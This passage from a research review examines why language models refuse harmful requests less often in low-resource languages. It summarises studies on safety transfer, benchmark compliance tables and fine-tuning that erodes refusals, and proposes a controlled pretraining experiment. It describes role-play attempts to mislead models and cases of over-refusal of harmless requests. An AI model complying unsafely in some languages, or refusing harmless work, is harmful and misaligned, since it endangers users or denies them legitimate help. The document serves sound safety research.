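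Yang and colleagues instead built safety training around the layer where activations group most by meaning. They trained a small classifier to recognize harmful requests from the activations at that layer, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. All the training was in English, Chinese and Korean. The table compares the method's unsafe compliance rates on MultiJail with the range for six standard tuning methods trained on the same three languages. It covers English and three languages that weren't in the training data.

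| Language | Qwen2.5-7B before | Standard methods | LASA | Llama-3.1-8B before | Standard methods | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 0–2% | 0% | 13% | 1–3% | 0% |
| Thai | 3% | 0–2% | 1% | 17% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Bengali | 27% | 11–19% | 5% | 39% | 9–17% | 5% |
| Swahili | 56% | 44–57% | 13% | 46% | 19–38% | 8% |

The standard methods made Qwen almost completely safe in English but hardly changed its behaviour in Swahili. LASA did much better there, using only English, Chinese and Korean examples. Qwen must therefore already have represented something about harm in Swahili that these examples could teach it to use. The result also suggests that ordinary safety training can depend too heavily on features of the training languages.

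Training the classifier on Llama's final layer instead of the middle layer raised the average unsafe compliance rate across Yang and colleagues' two benchmarks from 2.8% to 8.0%, compared with 4.4% for the best standard method. On HarmBench requests translated into Swahili, Qwen's rate fell from 86% but was still 25%. The main results don't include refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal, although scores on general ability tests held up.

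In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) identified neurons that contribute to refusals in each language and traced the connections between them from layer to layer. Languages that shared more of these connections with English tended to have lower unsafe compliance rates. Tuning only the parameters associated with the connections, less than 1% of the total, lowered Gemma-2-9B's unsafe compliance rate in Swahili on MultiJail from 14.6% to 2.9%. Ordinary supervised tuning lowered it only to 12.4%.

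Shared connections and safety probably both increase with the amount of text in a language, so the link between them doesn't show that one causes the other. A method that targets individual neurons instead of connections did nearly as well. Averaged over English and four other languages, it left Gemma with a rate of 3.3%, compared with 2.3% for Miao and colleagues' method. Tracing the connections may therefore add little once the right neurons are found.

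### What each explanation predicts for the dose-response curve

If Aziz and colleagues are right, a model should need less pretraining data in a language to recognize harmful requests than to refuse them. The refusal rate should also follow an S-shaped curve as the data increases, because refusal depends on whether a score passes a threshold. In the invented example, as the average score of harmful requests rises from 3 to 4, 5 and 6, the refusal rate rises from 16% to 50%, 84% and 98%. Equal steps in the score change the refusal rate more in the middle of the curve than near the top.

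This could explain some of the sharp drop in refusals in the low tier. Refusals fell nearly four times as much from the medium tier to the low tier as from the high tier to the medium. If the scores followed a bell curve with a fixed threshold and a constant spread, the average score would have fallen by about 0.37 standard deviations from high to medium and 0.96 from medium to low, only 2.6 times as much. A few examples in the target language could then let a model reach the same refusal rate with less pretraining data, as supporters of the safety-training view would expect.

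Oppong and colleagues' account suggests that English safety training does little in another language until the model has seen enough of that language to represent harm as it does in English, and does much more after that point. Swahili might already have passed that point in Llama but not in Mistral or Qwen. Such a threshold would favour the data-abundance view, at least for the languages with the least text.

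Ivanova's results look more gradual, with refusals falling steadily from English to Belarusian, Yoruba and the two languages in the lowest class. But five languages are too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a threshold. Belarusian also probably benefits from the large amount of Russian text, so its effective data may be much closer to that of a high-resource language than its class suggests.

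Yang and colleagues fitted a curve for recognition alone. They trained their classifier on English, Chinese and Korean requests in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, then tested how accurately it recognized harm in Swahili. They compared this accuracy with each model's Swahili MMLU score, x:

recognition accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−b × x))

Here c is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, a sets how far below that limit it starts, and b sets how quickly it rises. Each additional MMLU point closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to c. If ten more points halved the gap, another ten would halve it again. Recognition therefore improves quickly at first and then levels off, as it would if models needed only a moderate command of Swahili to recognize harmful requests.

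The curve fits closely (R² of 0.988), but it has three adjustable constants and the Qwen2.5 series includes only a few sizes. The models differ in size as well as in what they learned, so the horizontal axis measures ability in Swahili rather than the amount of Swahili text. To test whether recognition comes first, researchers would need to measure both recognition and refusal in models that differ only in how much text in a language they were trained on.

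## Experiments that set the amount of data

A researcher who trains several models from scratch can vary the amount of text in one language while keeping everything else the same. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the amount of text or from chance variation between training runs. Longpre and colleagues trained bilingual models with this kind of control, but measured only how well the models predicted text.

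Comparing two languages is harder, because Yoruba and English would differ in grammar and vocabulary even if a model saw equal amounts of both. One way to avoid this problem is to invent a second language that is identical to English.

### Two copies of English

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) duplicated every token in a model's English vocabulary. Models process tokens as numbers, and each copy had its own number, so text written in the copies was effectively in a foreign language with the same grammar and meaning as English. They randomly assigned each passage to the original or the copied language and trained small models on 1.2 billion tokens of books.

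They measured the effect of the second language by token efficiency, which is the number of tokens a model trained on one language alone would need to match the bilingual model's perplexity, divided by the number the bilingual model saw in that language. A value above 1 means the second language helped, and a value below 1 means it hurt. They repeated the experiment with English and French, once with separate vocabularies and once with the tokens common to both languages merged.

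| Languages | Share of the second language | Its perplexity | Perplexity with that text alone | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and its copy | 50% | 26.1 | 25.3 | 0.89 |
| English and its copy | 10% | 32.8 | 48.4 | 2.08 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 50% | 19.4 | 18.4 | 0.82 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 10% | 31.9 | 34.1 | 1.05 |
| English and French, shared tokens merged | 50% | 19.0 | 18.4 | 0.88 |
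| English and French, shared tokens merged | 10% | 29.0 | 34.1 | 1.27 |

When the training data was split evenly between English and its copy, the model became slightly worse at English, as if it had to learn the language twice with the same limited capacity. With a 90/10 split, the rarer copy's 120 million tokens were about as useful as 250 million. A dominant language therefore makes performance in the rarer one depend less on how much text it has. Cutting the text to a fifth raised perplexity from 25.3 to 48.4 in models trained on one language, but only from 26.1 to 32.8 on the copy.

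Schäfer and colleagues also trained the models on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks, using only the original English, and then tested them in the copy. This test is the most relevant to safety because it resembles giving a model safety training in English and testing it in Hindi. Models with more uneven pretraining data were more accurate in the copy, although they had seen less of it. This is the opposite of what would happen if skills learned in English simply carried over better to languages with more text.

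Schäfer and colleagues found a likely reason inside the models. With an even split, the representations of a token and its twin were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.02 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. At 90/10 the similarity was 0.28. The weight updates that a sentence and its copy would produce also became more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.07 to 0.53, so training on an English sentence also improved the model's handling of its copy.

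These results also conflict with the fixed transfer weight that ATLAS relies on. At 90/10, 1,080 million tokens of English added the equivalent of 130 million tokens to the copy, a weight of about 0.12. At 50/50, the weight was about −0.11. The two languages were identical in both cases, so the weight must depend on the mixture as well as on the pair of languages.

French benefited much less than the copy did. The token efficiency of French at 90/10 fell below 1 when training lasted longer, while the copy's rose above 3 with twice as much training. French and English sentences don't match token for token, and uneven data didn't make the model represent them more alike. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models this small rely mostly on surface features of text, which two copies share but two real languages don't. Larger models may depend more on meaning, and the benefit to the rarer language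 did nearly double in a larger model.

### Similarity between models that never shared a language

A bilingual model may represent two languages similarly because it learned them together, or because people use both to describe the same world. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with Goldfish, the single-language models that Arnett and Bergen used. Goldfish has versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text.

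They gave the same sentences, in translation, to two models at a time and compared the activations with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √( HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y) )

X and Y are the two models' activations, with one row for each sentence. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures whether pairs of sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. If each model had only one activation per sentence, CKA would be the square of the correlation between the two, so a correlation of 0.9 would give 0.81. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change the score, which matters because nothing makes separately trained models store the same idea in the same place.

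Across 36 pairs of languages, the largest models had an average CKA of 0.78 for translated sentences. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences in one language so that they no longer lined up with their translations, the average fell to 0.17. CKA was also far higher for English paired with Swahili or Amharic than for the shuffled sentences.

Similarity rose at every step from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 100 megabytes or more also have about three times as many parameters as those trained on less, so the rise from 10 to 100 could reflect more data, more parameters, or both. But the steps from 5 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 changed only the data. This is some of the most direct evidence for the data-abundance view, since more text in two languages made their representations more alike without any bilingual training. However, the amount of text increased in both languages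 together, whereas a commercial model is trained on a vast amount of English and a little Yoruba.

The third view also has some support. With 1,000 megabytes of data in every language, the best predictor of similarity was the grammatical distance between the two languages, which had a rank correlation of −0.64 with CKA. The 36 pairs come from only nine languages, so this correlation is less certain than it would be with 36 independent pairs.

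The similarity was close enough for one model to use another's activations. Zhou and colleagues found a rotation that aligned the English model's activations with the German model's. In a sentence asking for a country's capital, they replaced the German model's activations for that country with the rotated English activations for another, such as Italy. This made the German model more likely to name the second country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when they used the German model's own activations for the second country and about 50% when they used random ones.

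Similar representations don't guarantee that one language helps another, though. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) pretrained 39 models of a billion parameters on one or two languages each, changing only the tokenizer. When the tokenizer covered fewer languages, and so gave each one more of the vocabulary, the early and middle layers represented translations much more similarly. But the choice of tokenizer hardly changed the effect of adding English text. French benefited most, German was unaffected, and Arabic and Chinese got slightly worse.

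von Rad and colleagues measured transfer by how well the models predicted text. They also found that the better tokenizers made languages share more of the neurons that store facts, so refusal might benefit from similarity even if prediction doesn't. Nobody has tested this, because none of these models had safety training.

### The same model with different safety examples

Other researchers keep the pretraining fixed and change the safety examples. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had largely removed, and used DPO to teach the models to refuse again.

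The table gives unsafe compliance rates on 1,400 test requests per language. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Some requests use role-play or other attempts to mislead the model, so the rates aren't comparable with those for plain requests.

| Safety examples | Number | 8B, high-resource | 8B, others | 70B, high-resource | 70B, others |
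|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| High-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English examples alone removed most of the unsafe compliance in every group, but for the 70-billion-parameter model they left a clear gap. Adding the other languages nearly closed it. The clearest case is Slovenian, where unsafe compliance fell from 19.8% with English examples to 11.1% with the six high-resource languages and 1.5% with all 12. The larger sets also contain more examples, but the added languages probably mattered more, because doubling the number of examples from 17,334 to 34,668 helped far more than the sixfold increase before it.

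The paper's text describes the balanced set of 12 languages as the best for both models, but its table shows that this set was the worst of the four for the smaller model, with an average of 3.5% against 2.5% for English alone. The smaller model's results may differ partly because it often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe, even though the user may not be able to read it.

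Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples for each. In 7 of the 11 other languages, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. In Latvian, the model's unsafe compliance rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Its rate in English after Latvian training was 35.0%.

This fits the view that a model learns less from safety examples in a language it knows poorly. But software generated all the examples, and the Latvian ones may have been worse. The models had also been through Meta's safety training, so the new examples may only have restored behaviour they had already learned. The training pairs contained only harmful requests, and the main results don't include how often the models refused harmless ones, so the models may also have become too cautious.

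This study suggests that refusals spread widely once a model knows the languages reasonably well, as do the gains that Neuwinger and colleagues found in languages missing from their training set. Miao and colleagues, however, conclude that safety examples in high-resource languages contain useful knowledge, but that models can't reliably apply it in other languages without some examples in those languages.

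### Harmless training that changes refusals

Safety can also change when developers tune a model on data unrelated to safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless requests and answers from English into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They tuned six small models on one language at a time, then tested them on 440 harmful requests in English and in the tuning language. The table shows how often three of the models complied before and after one pass through the data.

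| Model | Tuning language | Compliance in English | Compliance in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
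| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The effect depended on the training language and the test language. After the same Hindi tuning, Llama complied more often in English and less often in Hindi. The effect also varied by model. Gemma became much less safe, while Qwen complied less, perhaps because the tuning damaged its general ability. Changes in scores on a short version of MMLU didn't consistently correlate with changes in compliance.

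The link with the amount of text was weak. For the small Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the tuning language rose more when that language had more resources (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). The other four models showed no significant relationship, and none of the six did when tested in English. None of the nine languages has as little text as Yoruba, and native speakers found 17% of the Irish translations they checked to be inaccurate.

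These results make it harder to attribute a safety gap to the number of safety examples a developer wrote in each language. Tuning a model on ordinary Portuguese customer-service conversations could change its refusals in Portuguese, English or both. An experiment on safety examples therefore needs a comparison group of models tuned on the same amount of harmless data in the same languages.

### An experiment that varies both doses

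No published study appears to have deliberately varied both the amount of pretraining text in a language and the safety examples in that language, and then measured safety. Shen and colleagues came close when they repeated their tuning on ALMA, but other researchers had chosen ALMA's extra text, and ALMA gave them only one comparison. Neuwinger and colleagues gave the same safety examples to Olmo and Apertus, which differ greatly in their multilingual pretraining. But the two models also differ in design, English data and earlier safety training.

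An experiment with copied languages could vary both. Researchers would pretrain each model on 20 billion tokens of English plus 20 million, 200 million, 2 billion or 20 billion tokens of a copy of English with its own vocabulary. They would train three models at each amount to measure chance variation, for a total of 12 runs. The 39 models that von Rad and colleagues trained on up to 30 billion tokens each took about 190 processor-hours on average, so a university group could run this experiment.

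Each of the 12 models would then go through four kinds of tuning:

- harmless examples in both languages, with no refusals
- the same, with some of the English examples replaced by refusals
- the same, with some of the copy's examples replaced by refusals
- the same, with refusals in both languages

All four sets would be the same size, and the three with refusals would contain the same number of refusals. This avoids the problem in RefusEU, where sets with more languages also had more examples. Because tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining, producing the 48 tuned models would take little more compute than pretraining the original 12.

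Adding text in the copy also lengthens training, which could improve a model by itself. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of bilingual pretraining, controls for this with two comparisons. The bilingual and English-only models get the same amount of English in one and the same total amount of training in the other. The strictest version also uses different English documents for the two models. The new experiment would need similar controls, including a few models that receive extra English in place of the copy.

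The researchers would measure capability in both languages, refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests with nearly the same wording, and unsafe compliance. Copied languages have another advantage here, because software can convert a request into the copy, and the answer back into English, without changing a word. This removes translation errors, and the judge only has to read English.

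The same models could show whether refusal carries over as a rule about harm or as a habit tied to certain words. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tests a similar question about grammar. It first trains models on sentences that either show which of two rules is right or fit both, and then on a second language whose sentences always fit both. For refusal, some models would see English examples that answer harmless requests containing a dangerous-sounding word, such as a request about killing weeds. The refusals in the copy would fit both the rule and the habit. If the models that saw those English examples answered harmless requests about killing weeds in the copy, and the others refused, the rule about harm would have carried over from English.

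### What each view predicts

The table gives invented refusal rates for harmful requests in the copy, when the pretraining data contains either a little or a lot of text in the copy. The refusals in the tuning data are all in English for the first and third columns, and in both languages for the other two.

| Explanation | Little text, English refusals | Little text, refusals in both | Much text, English refusals | Much text, refusals in both |
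|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data decides | 20% | 25% | 90% | 92% |
| Safety training decides | 35% | 85% | 45% | 92% |
| Safety training works only above a threshold | 20% | 25% | 45% | 92% |

On the data-abundance view, the refusal rate rises with the amount of text, and refusals in the copy add almost nothing. On the safety-training view, those refusals add about 50 points whether text is scarce or plentiful. In the last row, they add 5 points when text is scarce and 47 when it is plentiful. In that case, researchers would conclude that safety training hardly works if they studied only languages with little text, and that it works very well if they studied only languages with more. This may be why Shen and colleagues and Neuwinger and colleagues reached different conclusions, and an experiment that varied both the amount of text and the number of refusals could test this.

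To test the third view, researchers would have to vary how closely the copy resembles English while keeping both doses fixed. They could change its word order, limit its text to scripture and encyclopedia articles, or merge some of its tokens with the English ones. They could also swap words in the text of the larger language during pretraining, as in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), where this improved performance in the smaller language and made training up to twice as fast.

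If script or structure causes the safety gaps, changing them should matter more than a tenfold change in the amount of text. A copy of English with entirely separate tokens is like English in a new alphabet, so supporters of a script effect would expect some gap even with this copy, and a smaller one as the languages share more tokens. If the weaker form of the view is right, the changes need only shift the dose-response curve noticeably.

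At the highest dose, the copy has as much text as English. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiment, skills carried over worst when the text was split evenly between languages. A model trained to refuse only in English might therefore refuse less often in a copy with 20 billion tokens than in one with 2 billion, which would not fit any of the three views.

### What small models could not show

A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is too weak to give useful help with a poison. Its unsafe compliance rate would be low in every language, so the experiment couldn't show whether harm peaks at an intermediate amount of pretraining data. Researchers could partly get around this by training the model to refuse harmless questions it can answer, such as simple ones about geography. They could then measure how often it refuses and how good its answers are when it doesn't. But recognizing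 a question about geography is much easier than recognizing harm, which can depend on what the user intends.

Transfer also changes with model size, and Schäfer and colleagues' models had at most 336 million parameters. Safety can be even less predictable. Hawkins and colleagues found that English tuning more than doubled the compliance of Gemma-3-1B but barely changed that of Gemma-3-4B. A curve drawn from small models might therefore have the wrong shape for a model a hundred times larger.

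Researchers could study large models with less compute by taking an already pretrained model, such as Apertus-70B, and continuing its pretraining with different amounts of a copied language. The model would already be good enough at English to give competent answers. But it would be trained on the copy only at the end of pretraining, so the amounts wouldn't be comparable with those of a language included from the start.
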